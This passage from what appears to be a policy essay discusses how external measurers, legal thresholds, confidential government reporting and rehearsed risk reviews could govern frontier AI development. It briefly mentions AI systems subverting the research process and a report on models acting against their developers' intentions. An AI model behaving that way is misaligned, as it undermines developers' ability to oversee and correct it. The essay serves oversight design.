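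This is the full threshold design, with an outside measurer and a consequence that the company can't waive. Over the six generations of models that Häggström assumed, the longer wait would add 12 to 18 months, compared with 84 days for Anthropic's own. The law would still need to set the levels of ability, which is the difficult part, and it would bind only companies in its jurisdiction.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that it would constrain companies. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Whoever measures a legal threshold would need the power to reject a company's answer, and regulators would need enough expertise to use that power.

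### Measuring, reporting and rehearsing

METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of independent measurement. METR found that the public risk report understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have discovered from the report alone. But METR had no power to declare the threshold crossed. That decision belonged to Anthropic, whose responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In his reply to METR, which ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised a report that would include where Anthropic stands relative to its policy. A stronger design would let the measurer announce the crossing and give the company a fixed period to contest it.

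Measurers also need access, and companies have reasons to limit it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host outside evaluators with employee-like access, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies are giving less than they promised, because an evaluator who can see everything can also see their trade secrets.

The confidential reports to governments that Chan and colleagues recommend could get around part of this problem if they were compulsory. Governments could combine the reported figures into industry totals and announce that AI research had passed a threshold without revealing any one company's secrets. The most promising figures include how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and how companies divide their computing power. If one company claimed to have slowed down, the totals could also show whether others had too.

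A threshold could also combine two measures. Chan and colleagues think it could be a serious concern if companies used AI in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-written research rose. A threshold that requires both increases would raise fewer false alarms and be harder to manipulate, because a company would have to distort two sets of records. But the warning would come later if one measure responded slowly.

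Companies can shorten their response time by rehearsing. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions, and said it was practice for duties its policy might later impose. It published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. A rehearsal like this lets a company learn, while little is at stake, which data are missing and how long a review takes.

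If rehearsal cut the response time from four months to two, the trigger in the 40-hour example could rise from 20 hours to 28. On the same reading of METR's uncertainty as before, the chance that a model at the trigger is already past 40 hours would rise from about 14% to 29%, making a halt easier to justify to the people who have to pay for it. But that higher chance is also a reason to set the trigger somewhat below 28 hours and keep some of the saved time as a margin.
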